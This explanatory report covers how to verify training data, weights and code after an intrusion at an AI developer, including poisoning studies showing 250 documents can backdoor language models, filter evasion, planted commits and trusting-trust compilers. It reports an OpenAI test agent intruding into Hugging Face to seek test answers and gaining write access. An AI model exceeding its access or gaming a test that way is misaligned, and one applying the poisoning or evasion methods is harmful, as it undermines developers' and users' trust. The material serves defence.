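*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them,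 including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The other half, all smaller models, trained on half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and ran each combination three times.

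Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers ran 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much it raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

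The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attack worked about equally well whether they mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The study also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

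Later work has tested more harmful behaviour, but on smaller models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor survived the clean training, and a trigger could make the agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of the test prompts, though only one training run tested that amount. In tests with more poisoned text, the attack worked better on larger models than on smaller ones.

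*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend for a planted preference for one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Nobody appears to have published a comparable pretraining experiment above 13 billion parameters. For the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents is therefore a reasonable number to plan around, but that number has not been proven dangerous, and a smaller one cannot be assumed safe.

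### Why reading a sample is weak

Suppose 250 documents in a dataset of a billion are bad. A document drawn at random has a 1 in 4 million chance of being bad, so the chance that a random sample of *n* documents misses all 250 is (1 − 1/4,000,000)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*n*/4,000,000). A sample of a million documents has a 78% chance of missing them all. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a sample of about 12 million documents (4,000,000 × ln 20).

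| Documents sampled | Chance of missing all 250 | Time for one person, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.75% | 4 weeks |
| 1 million | 78% | 8 years |
| 12 million | 5% | 100 years |

These figures assume that the reader recognizes every bad document in the sample. If readers notice only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. Several hundred random tokens would be obvious, but many of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned fine-tuning data that an AI reviewer failed to detect even when told exactly how the attack worked.

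Software can scan the whole dataset instead of a sample, but it also has to recognize poisoned items. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images with captions, caught an average of 98.4% of them and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean items. At those rates, a billion items would produce 54 million false alarms. A developer might accept that and discard everything flagged, which would leave about four of the 250 bad items. But an intruder who can write to the dataset could add 16,000 bad items instead, and about 250 would get through.

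Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the same point about filters in general. Even a filter that catches 99.9% of poison fails if the attacker supplies a thousand times as much poison, which may still be a tiny part of the dataset. An intruder inside the cluster may be able to bypass the filter by adding documents after it has run.

Results on text can be much worse than *TraceGuard*'s. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on fine-tuning data, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. *GradSentry* (2026) reports better results from examining each example's gradient. This method is practical for a small fine-tuning set, but the paper does not show that it works for pretraining.

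### Finding what changed

After an intrusion, the developer can check whether anyone changed the dataset while the intruder had access, which is much easier than judging whether each document is harmful. They can do this by comparing the restored files with a manifest that has a hash for every file, if they stored the manifest in a hash registry. Hashing each document as well locates changes more precisely. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a billion documents take up 32 GB, which is very little compared with the text itself.

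Versioned storage keeps a manifest for every past state of the dataset. A change creates a new file and a new manifest instead of overwriting the old ones, so software can compare any two manifests and list everything added, removed or replaced between them. Suppose the hypothetical dataset has 100,000 files of 10,000 documents each, and 12 files have changed since day 30. Staff then need to review at most 120,000 documents instead of a billion, and perhaps only a few hundred if the manifests list individual documents.

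Starting from day 30 leaves some margin in case the intruder arrived earlier than investigators think. Many of the changes will be legitimate. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve each change to a dataset and logging every filter and transformation the developer applies. Staff can compare the list of changes with those approvals and first check any change that has no recorded approval. The old files and manifests need write-once storage, as a hash registry does.

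The comparison must also cover the files that the training run reads. Developers usually convert text to tokens in advance and save the result, so an intruder could alter the token files without changing the text. Because tokenization is deterministic, staff can tokenize the checked text again with a trusted copy of the tokenizer, pack it into files in the same way and compare the hashes.

### Comparing with the source and cleaning the data again

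If there is no trustworthy manifest, the developer can compare the restored data with another copy, inside or outside the company. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, publish regular snapshots. Publishers and labelling companies may still have the files they supplied.

A match with the source shows that nobody changed the data after it arrived, but the source may already have been bad. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can predict when Wikipedia's snapshot software will copy a page and edit the page just beforehand. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad edit permanently, as does every exact copy of it.

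Outside sources hold only raw data, while the dataset used for training is the product of a long cleaning process. The pipeline extracts text from web pages, drops duplicates, removes pages in the wrong language and discards pages that a classifier rates as poor. To check the finished dataset, the developer can run the pipeline again:

1. Obtain the raw data from a trusted copy, and open it on a clean machine with loading scripts disabled.
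2. Get the pipeline's code, settings and classifiers from copies that the intruder could not reach.
3. Run the pipeline and hash each document in the result.
4. Compare these hashes with those of the restored dataset, and investigate any document that appears in only one of them.

A few differences are likely even without tampering. For example, the software may keep a different copy of a duplicated page, or a page's quality score may fall just on the other side of the cutoff. But a document that the intruder inserted after cleaning will have no counterpart in the raw data. If the developer recorded a web address and collection date for every document, as Banerjee and Aarne advise, staff can search for such documents before repeating the whole process.

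The intruder may have weakened the filters too. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples in the input to see whether the filters still catch them. This would expose a filter that had stopped working, but might miss one that the intruder had altered to let through a particular kind of document.

Cleaning the data again won't reliably remove poison that was already in the raw data. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on web pages and ran the pages through filters from a recent open dataset. About 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments, so the filters barely distinguished the two. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In the same study, rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

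### Datasets stored as web links

Some large image datasets are distributed as a list of captions and links, without the images, because of storage costs, copyright or privacy. A developer who backed up only the list has to download every image again after the attack, and whoever now controls each web address decides what the developer receives. The images can change while the list stays the same, so each image needs a hash of its own content in addition to any hash of the list.

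Carlini and colleagues found that anyone could take over part of such a dataset by buying expired internet domains. Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, would have cost $60. Few datasets had adequate hashes. The hashes released with LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, covered the text of the link and caption but not the image. Two older face datasets had proper hashes, but nearly all the download tools did not check them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted the recommended checks.

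Exact hashes also reject harmless changes, because a website that resizes or recompresses an image changes its hash. By August 2022, 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed noticeably. A developer that re-downloaded such a dataset and enforced exact hashes would lose at least 45% of it. Carlini and colleagues looked at a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious, but they could not compare the files exactly because nobody had saved the originals. Backing up the images themselves is much better wherever the law allows it.

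### What the NSA and CISA recommend

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the main official guidance on protecting training data. The NSA, the US National Security Agency, issued it in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, and they do not appear to have revised it since. They wrote it mainly for organizations that use AI, but much of it also suits a developer recovering from an attack:

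- **Hashes.** Use them to check data in storage and in transit. Publishers of link-based datasets should attach a hash to each item, and users should discard any download that does not match.
- **Signatures.** Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new version. The agencies advise using signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break.
- **Provenance.** Record where data came from and every change to it in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. Save an altered item as a new entry.

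The agencies also advise checking the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. This rule is sensible for the first run after a restore, provided the certificate and the checking software come from outside the old network.

The guidance is less definite about data that was already bad when it arrived. Pages crawled from the open web have no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest relying on material that appears on many independent sites and advise organizations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. They call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method.

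Newer evidence casts doubt on their recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could implant a backdoor in both the smallest models and the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Training only on clean data after the poison did weaken a similar backdoor, but slowly. A developer that knows which documents are bad should remove them and return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them.

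## How is restored training code checked?

Training code is easier to check than weights or data because people can read it. Most developers keep it in Git, a version-control system that stores every past state of a project. Each engineer normally works on a clone, a copy of the project with its full history, so a wiped server rarely held the only copy.

### How Git links each change to the ones before it

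In Git, a commit is a saved state of the project. Git calculates a hash for every file and puts these hashes in a list called a tree. The commit contains the hash of the tree, the identifier of the previous commit, an author's name, a date and a short message. The hash of all this is the commit's identifier.

Suppose the code has three commits, A, B and C, and an intruder changes one line in A. The file's hash changes, so the tree's hash and A's identifier change too. B contains A's old identifier, so the intruder has to rewrite B to point to the new A. That changes B's identifier, so C has to be rewritten too. Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, notes that hashing the latest commit in effect hashes everything before it. Anyone who knows C's original 40-character identifier can therefore check the whole history.

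As with a transparency log, an intruder could rewrite the whole history and keep it internally consistent, so the developer has to compare the restored history with an identifier stored elsewhere.

### Comparing the restored server with developers' clones

Staff should first fetch the restored history into a new, empty repository in the clean recovery environment, because copying the server's folder would also copy its settings and scripts, some of which can run commands. They should then run `git fsck`, which recalculates the hash of every stored object. Finally, they should compare the latest commit on each branch (a named line of development) with the latest commit on the same branch in a clone that the intruder could not reach.

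| Result | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The latest commits are the same | The two histories are identical | Nothing more for that branch |
| The server has the clone's latest commit and some newer ones | Nobody changed the shared part | Review the newer commits |
| The server lacks the clone's latest commit | Someone rewrote history or moved the branch, or the backup is older than the clone | Find the last commit they share and investigate what follows |

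Suppose one of the hypothetical developer's engineers last updated the copy of the code on a laptop on day 30 and has kept the laptop switched off since. If the restored server contains that laptop's latest commit, staff have confirmed every earlier commit with one comparison. They still have to review the commits from days 31 to 60, which total 1,500 at an assumed 50 a day.

The developers of Linux relied on this kind of comparison in 2011, after an intruder gained full control of the main server of kernel.org, which distributes the Linux source code. According to eWeek's *Attackers Hit Kernel.org but Linux Kernel Likely Spared*, the intruder had apparently used a stolen login. In the Linux Foundation's *The cracking of kernel.org*, the kernel developer Jonathan Corbet argued that Linux users need not worry about the source code. Thousands of computers held copies of the repository, and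 many developers updated theirs several times a day, so Git would soon have warned them about any rewritten history. If the intruder had added new patches instead, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, would have noticed the next time he sent changes from his own copy on another machine.

In *kernel.org compromised*, zooko (2011), a reader who had downloaded Linux from the server a few days earlier, accepted everything Corbet had written but pointed out that Git did not help someone who had only a fresh copy. An AI developer's newly built machines are in the same position if they get their code only from the restored server.

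The intruder could also have submitted changes through a developer's own computer, and Git would have recorded them as normal work. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *kernel.org Infrastructure Compromise* quotes a warning that intruders had broken into some developers' systems. The foundation says the attack probably did not involve source code, so the attack did not test Corbet's argument. The argument is still convincing for old commits, but weaker for a company whose clones are mostly on one network.

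### Malicious commits and settings that Git does not protect

On 28 March 2021, two malicious commits appeared on the server that held the source code for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. They were labelled as typo fixes and carried the names of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and a maintainer, Nikita Popov. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) explains that Git lets people enter any author name. The new code would have let an attacker run commands on a web server by sending it a specially written request.

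Contributors found the backdoor in PHP's source code when they looked closely at a line that ran text as code, according to Cybersecurity Help's *PHP maintainer releases update on PHP source code compromise*. The project removed both commits before they went into production, TechSpot (2021) reports.

The project took longer to find out how the commits had arrived. Popov first cut off Lerdorf's account, although anyone with write access could have used Lerdorf's name. After the second commit, he checked the server's usual log of submissions, and neither commit was there. In *Changes to Git commit workflow* (Popov, 2021), he therefore blamed a compromised server and announced a move to GitHub. But Popov had not known that the old server also accepted submissions over the web with just a password, and the web logs showed both commits. The project then concluded that a leaked password database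 was a more likely cause than a compromised server.

The two malicious commits were valid additions to PHP's history, so comparing the repository with old clones would not have exposed them. People caught them by reading the code, which was easier because PHP's code is public and the backdoor was fairly conspicuous. Far fewer people would read a private training repository, and a subtle change there would be harder to notice.

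Signed commits would have made the false names in the PHP attack easier to spot. A signature covers the commit's contents, including the hash of its tree and the identifier of the previous commit. If PHP had required signatures, the attacker would have needed Lerdorf's or Popov's private key as well as a password. An intruder who controls an engineer's laptop may be able to sign with the key on it, so signed commits still need review.

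The chain of commits does not record everything that affects the code. A branch name is a movable label, and an intruder can point it at an old commit with a known security flaw without altering any commit. Hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, are not copied when a repository is cloned. The hosting service keeps separate settings, such as who may approve a change, which machines run automated jobs and which passwords those jobs receive. After an intrusion, staff should recreate these settings from a written list instead of restoring them. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reports that the upcoming Git 2.98 includes a new page on which security boundaries Git enforces and which are the user's responsibility.

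### The move from SHA-1 to SHA-256

Git has used SHA-1 since 2005, and researchers can now produce two files with the same SHA-1 hash. Chacon puts the cost at a few tens of thousands of dollars. As with MD5, an intruder could swap two files that they prepared together, but could not replace a file that honest engineers wrote earlier. A signature on the commit would still verify after the swap.

According to Git's documentation, versions since 2.13 use a hardened form of SHA-1 that resists the best-known attack, published in 2017. The project chose SHA-256 as the replacement in 2018, but the change is still incomplete. Git 3.0 will use SHA-256 by default for new repositories, and the project has no plan to drop SHA-1 for existing ones. In early December 2026, according to Nesbitt, the project was previewing the third-to-last release before 3.0.

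Chacon thinks moving Git from SHA-1 to SHA-256 will cause far more trouble than it is worth, because collisions are hard to exploit and so many tools depend on SHA-1. Compatibility has been a problem. Michal (2025), in *When should we release Git 3.0?*, reported that GitHub rejected SHA-256 repositories at the time. Converting a repository also does not strengthen its old signatures.

A developer recovering from an attack does not need to settle this argument if it has exported the whole repository to one file each day and recorded each export's SHA-256 hash in the hash registry. Those hashes would expose a swapped file in the repository even if its SHA-1 hash still matched.

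### From source code to the program that runs

A clean repository is not enough if the cluster runs different code. In 2024, one part of a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, was not in the repository but only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source code that users download. Walton (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, quotes the disclosure by Andres Freund, who found this while investigating why remote logins were using so much processing power.

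Malka explains that the harmful machine code was in the xz Git repository, disguised as compressed test files. It did nothing there, but the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 had an altered build script that extracted the code and added it to the finished program. Someone who built xz directly from the repository would not have activated the backdoor.

Comparing each archive with the matching commit would have revealed the altered script. Someone reviewing only the repository would have had to be suspicious of an unreadable test file. Training repositories often have similar files, such as sample tensors and small test datasets, so staff should regenerate or delete them. They should also rebuild programs from the reviewed commit instead of restoring old release archives.

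Most training code depends on hundreds of outside libraries. A lock file can record the exact version and hash of each one, and the installer can reject any download that does not match. This prevents someone from quietly replacing a library on the company's internal server, but not from editing the lock file. Changing one line in that file can bring in thousands of lines of new code, so reviewers need to check what the new version contains.

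Containers have a similar weakness when jobs select them by a tag, such as "training-v2", because someone can move the tag to another container. A digest is safer because it is the hash of a manifest covering all the container's layers. If the job records from day 45 contain only a tag, staff may not be able to tell which container ran that day.

A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and instructions always produce identical files. Two teams can then build the training software on separate machines and compare hashes. A mismatch may mean that one machine has added something to the program, but harmless details such as the build time can also cause one unless developers remove them or set them to fixed values in advance. Even then, if both machines use the same malicious library, they will produce the same malicious program and the hashes will match.

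### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Ken Thompson, 1984) describes an attack that leaves no trace in any source code. An altered compiler adds a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. When the altered compiler compiles a new version of itself, it also inserts the code that does both of these things. The attacker can then delete the malicious source code, because anyone who uses the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler from clean source will get another altered compiler.

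David A. Wheeler proposed a test for this attack in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as that source code describes, although its bytes will differ from the suspect compiler's.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
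3. Compare the new program with the suspect compiler. If the source code is the true origin of the suspect compiler and the builds are reproducible, the two should be identical.

The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it does not contain a matching attack. The test cannot detect malicious code that is visible in the source, so people still have to review it. The test also requires access to the source code, and NVIDIA does not publish all of it for its GPU compilers.

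For most AI developers, installing an official copy of the compiler, obtained outside the old network, on the rebuilt build machines is more practical than diverse double-compiling. They should also delete stored caches of compiled GPU code, because an old cache could reintroduce altered programs. Diverse double-compiling is more relevant to a developer that maintains its own compiler and has only copies that the intruder could reach.

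### Small changes that matter in training code

An intruder can change what a model learns by editing a few lines that look like routine adjustments.

| Part of the code | A possible small change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Exempting one website from quality checks | Poisoned documents enter the training data |
| Loss mask, which decides which tokens the model learns from | Ignoring answers that contain a refusal | The model never learns to refuse |
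| Reward function, which scores answers in reinforcement learning | Adding a small bonus for recommending one product | The model learns to favour that product |
| Evaluation script | Leaving out test cases that fail | Staff do not notice the other changes |

Ordinary tests can easily miss these changes. They usually run the code on a few invented examples and check that it finishes and returns numbers in the right format. An altered loss mask would pass unless one of the examples contained a refusal. The model's average error would also keep falling during training, since nearly all of the training data would be unaffected. An intruder who can edit the code can often edit its tests in the same commit.

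Running the old and new versions on the same real data is more informative. Staff could score 100,000 stored answers with both the day-30 reward function and the restored one, then examine every answer whose score changed. If the scoring has no random steps, even a tiny difference needs an explanation. This takes much less compute than testing a trained model, but it will miss a change that affects only inputs absent from the stored data.

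Some altered code may not have run yet. The hypothetical model is still learning from ordinary text on day 60, and reinforcement learning normally comes later. If the intruder edited the reward function on day 45, the finished model could turn out badly even if all 60 checkpoints are sound.

### How well automated reviewers find planted changes

AI reviewers can help check 1,500 commits, but the published results are mixed. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) planted 208 working attacks in ten software projects and tested six combinations of reviewing tool and AI model. The reviewers caught between 42% and 79% of the attacks when each was submitted as a single change. Splitting an attack into several changes made little difference. Detection fell to between 29% and 69% when the parts were combined with genuine improvements, under a description that plausibly explained both.

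The way reviewers received the changes mattered more. One test mixed the parts of each attack with 24 harmless changes. Three tools using the same model caught 50–60% of the attacks when they reviewed one change at a time, but only 16–22% when they reviewed all the changes together. So asking an AI model to review a month of commits at once is a poor method.

In one case the reviewer described both harmful edits correctly but took them for deliberate choices that made the software more convenient. A reviewer could make the same mistake with altered training code, because a new filter exemption or reward bonus may have a legitimate purpose. The projects were mostly web software, and every attack broke a security rule in a way the researchers could demonstrate. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, but no comparable published test on training code seems to exist.

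*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that checks code without an AI reviewer. Lily runs the new version of a program on many generated inputs for ten minutes and monitors the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Lily raises an alarm only if an input produces a set of system calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

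Lily detected backdoored commits in an average of 90% of trials and backdoored releases in 83%. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. Lily needs a clean older version of the code for comparison. It would probably miss an altered reward function, which can change a score without making new system calls, so it is more useful for checking the programs around the training run, such as download tools and job launchers.

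### An order for reviewing the changes

The hypothetical developer could start from the day-30 code and add later changes back only after reviewing them. Going back to day-30 weights would discard a month of training, whereas most of the code changes are easy to reapply. A careful order would be:

1. List every commit since day 30, including those on side branches, and compare the list with submission logs stored outside the old network. Look first at commits with no matching log entry, missing signatures or unusual submission times.
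2. Ask each named author to confirm their commits from a clean machine. This can expose false names quickly. If an AI agent wrote the code, staff can check the task it had been given.
3. Review anything that can run before training starts, including automated job files, build scripts, container definitions and lock files. Do this before building the software.
4. Review the evaluation scripts and tests, or use the day-30 versions, because staff will rely on them to check everything else.
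5. Review the code that the resumed run will use immediately. This includes the code that loads checkpoints, selects and orders data, calculates the loss and updates the weights.
6. Review reward functions, graders and other code for later stages before those stages begin.
7. Leave the remaining tools and experiments out of the new cluster until someone needs them.

For steps 3 to 6, a person who knows that part of the code should read each change, and an AI reviewer should examine it separately. Someone should then read the combined difference between day 30 and the proposed new version, because two changes that look harmless individually may be harmful together.

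## What can be said when attackers claim to have altered something?

Suppose that on day 62, the day after the wipe, the intruder posts a message claiming to have put a backdoor in the hypothetical developer's model. The message takes a minute to write, but to investigate it the developer might have to check 60 checkpoints, a billion documents, 1,500 recent commits and every container the run used. Even then, the developer could not rule out a well-hidden backdoor in the weights. A false claim can also do damage if customers stop trusting the model or the developer discards three weeks of sound training.

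Vague claims are the hardest to answer. If the intruder says they changed the reward function on day 45, staff know which file and day to check, but if they say only that they changed something, no check can prove them wrong.

### Claims on the public record

There appears to be no public case in which attackers claimed to have altered an AI developer's weights or training data. The closest recent claim was about theft. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories it said it had stolen from the French AI company Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group wanted about $25,000 and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* described the claims as unverified at the time. Mistral confirmed that attackers had contaminated some of its software development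 packages, but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

Attackers can prove theft more easily than alteration, because they can publish some of the stolen files and the victim will recognize them. But a genuine sample shows only that the attackers could read the files. TeamPCP, for example, could have copied all 450 repositories without changing any of them.

Attackers can also alter a model without telling anyone. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder swapped Prime Intellect's hosted DeepSeek model in November 2026, and that the company itself disclosed the swap nine days after it ended. There are too few cases to estimate how often a claim of altered weights would be true.

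### How much a claim should change the estimate

A claim is evidence of alteration only if intruders who altered something are more likely to make it than intruders who did not. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds, where a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of a claim if the intruder altered something ÷ chance of a claim if they did not)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule. In this example, investigators put the chance of alteration at 10% before hearing from the intruder.

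| Chance that a saboteur would announce a change | Chance that an intruder who changed nothing would claim one | Probability of alteration after a claim | Probability of alteration after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 3% | 12% |
| 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |

In the first row, saboteurs and bluffers are equally likely to announce a change, so the announcement leaves the probability at 10%. The second row fits an intruder who wants to use a backdoor later and so has a strong reason to keep it secret. The third fits an extortionist who alters files to sell the victim a list of the changes. However, an extortionist could also bluff, which would move the probability back towards 10%.

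The developer rarely knows which sort of intruder it is dealing with, so neither a claim without evidence nor silence should much change its estimate of whether something was altered. In the second row, an intruder who says nothing is slightly more likely to have altered something than investigators first thought. A developer that examined its checkpoints only after receiving a claim would probably miss the intruders who most wanted to keep a backdoor secret.

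A specific claim is still worth checking early if the check is quick. But the intruder may have chosen the details to mislead. They could name the dataset so that staff spend a week on it, or say they altered the day-60 checkpoint so that staff return to an older one that the intruder really did alter. Staff should therefore add the claim to their list of checks without dropping anything else.

### Evidence that would carry weight

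A claim deserves much more weight if it comes with something that an intruder who altered nothing would struggle to produce.

The intruder might supply a trigger phrase and say what the model will do when it appears. If the model does exactly that, and doesn't do it for similar phrases, the claim becomes much more credible. But the model may still be unaltered, because an intruder who stole the weights could have run an automated search for text that makes it misbehave.

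If attackers claim to have planted a backdoor triggered by a certain phrase, staff can test the claim by trying the phrase on older checkpoints. If, for example, it works on every checkpoint from day 45 onwards but on none before, something probably changed that day. If it also works on the day-39 checkpoint, the phrase may exploit an ordinary weakness, or the intruder may have arrived earlier than investigators thought. If the phrase does nothing, that counts against the claim, but the model could still have a different backdoor.

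The intruder might publish a hash and claim it belongs to their altered version of the day-39 checkpoint. If the restored file has that hash but the earliest entry in the hash registry is different, someone has replaced the file, and the intruder evidently knew about it. If the published hash matches both the restored file and the registry, the match shows only that the intruder had read the file or its manifest.

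If the intruder describes the change by quoting a document they say they planted, staff can search the dataset for that exact text, then use old manifests to find out when it arrived. Staff should also check whether a colleague approved the document, because an intruder could quote a genuine one that they had only read.

**Proof of write access** shows that the intruder could have altered something, not that they did. The hypothetical developer already knows that the intruder could write to the cluster, because the intruder wiped it. Proof that the intruder could also write to the hash registry would be much more serious, since staff rely on the registry to check everything else.

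Staff should test a supposed trigger only on an isolated copy of the model. If the intruder sends a file as proof, they should treat it as if it contained malware.

### How three victims established their answers

RubyGems, F5 and Hugging Face each had to tell the public whether an intruder had altered software or data that other people relied on. As far as their accounts show, none was responding to an attacker's claim, but they needed the same kinds of evidence that answering one would require.

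#### RubyGems

RubyGems.org is the main public repository of packages, called gems, for the programming language Ruby. On 30 January 2013 an intruder ran code on its server and could have altered gems that people were about to install. Evan (2013), in *Data Verification*, explains how volunteers checked them. One volunteer downloaded every gem from the site's storage and calculated its hash. Others, who ran mirrors of the site, compared those hashes with the hashes of their own copies. As with kernel.org in 2011, the most useful evidence was on computers that the victim did not run.

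The volunteers confirmed 95% of the gems against more than one source. They then set aside gems that the site had already withdrawn, which the mirrors would no longer have. For gems added in the previous 20 days, they relied on the storage service's logs. Only 80 gems remained, all prerelease versions. The team removed these and began asking their authors to upload new ones.

What could be verified varied by mirror. *AT&T RubyGems mirror checksums* (drbrain, 2013) lists hashes from a copy made around 26 November 2012. An intruder who gained access in late January could not have affected that copy, but it held only 84% of the gems and no prerelease versions.

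Evan concluded that every gem on the site was "tamper-free". The evidence supported this well for most gems, but the claim was a little strong for the newest ones, because a log entry is weaker evidence than a second copy. According to Gemfury's *Vulnerability Explained* (2013), the volunteers fixed the flaw, verified the gems and moved the service to new servers within 53 hours.

#### F5

F5 sells products that manage and protect traffic on company networks. Reuters (2025) reports that on 9 August 2025 the company discovered a state-backed intruder had long-term access to the systems where F5 developed its BIG-IP software. The intruder had stolen some of the source code and details of security flaws that F5 had not yet made public.

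F5 commissioned reviews from two security companies, NCC Group and IOActive, because its code is private and it could not ask the public to compare copies. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* states that the company has no evidence that its source code or its build and release systems were modified, and that both reviews validated this assessment.

Outside reviewers with access to private systems can examine much more than the public can, but the public has to trust that the reviewers looked in the right places and would have recognized a subtle change. A developer that hires reviewers after an intrusion should ask them to publish what they examined, which period their review covered and whether they compared the code with copies the intruder could not reach.

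#### Hugging Face

The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an AI agent from an OpenAI test. It was apparently looking for the test's answers, so it had little obvious reason to alter anyone's models. But it had gained the ability to change some of the company's source code, so Hugging Face had to find out whether it had done so.

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes the results. Hugging Face confirmed the write access, but its review found no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to workflows (automated jobs that can build and publish software). Its published container images and packages also matched their expected digests.

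Comparing digests would reveal any package replaced after Hugging Face built it, as long as the intruder could not edit the list of expected digests. Reviewing the commits and workflows could reveal a change made before the build.

In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that its images and packages were "verified clean", but only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. The more cautious wording makes sense, because users constantly change their own models and datasets, and the company may have no fixed list of what each should contain. In a later summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that the agent accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

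*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls Hugging Face's results "bounded findings". For example, the company found no database writes from the machines it examined, but this does not rule out writes from any machines it did not examine. Hugging Face said that outside forensic specialists had supported its work, but noze noted that independent confirmation was still missing after the timeline came out.

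### What each public statement commits the victim to

Victims use several phrases that sound alike but make different promises. In rough order of strength, from weakest to strongest, they are:

| Statement | What the victim commits itself to | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of tampering" | It knows of no sign of a change | Nobody looked closely, or the intruder destroyed the evidence |
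| "Reviewed and found none" | Someone examined particular systems for changes | The review missed a change, or the change was somewhere else |
| "Matches an independent record" | The files are identical to those recorded on a particular date, and the intruder could not edit the record | Someone altered the files before that date |
| "Confirmed by outsiders" | A named outsider carried out a check and reached the same result | The outsider's check could not detect the change |

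The strength of the last statement depends heavily on what the outsiders did. An outside company that only reads the victim's report and agrees that it contains no evidence of tampering adds very little evidence. Outsiders who compare the files with their own older copies provide the strongest evidence of the four. The RubyGems team also published its hashes and tools so that people who did not trust the volunteers could repeat the work.

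Bayes' rule also shows why a victim should describe its review. Suppose again that the prior chance of alteration is 10%, and that the review never raises a false alarm. If the review would catch an alteration 95% of the time, finding nothing reduces the probability to about 0.6%. If it would catch one only half the time, the probability falls to about 5%. If it could not have detected the change at all, the probability stays at 10%. In all three cases, the victim could truthfully say that it had reviewed its systems and found nothing.

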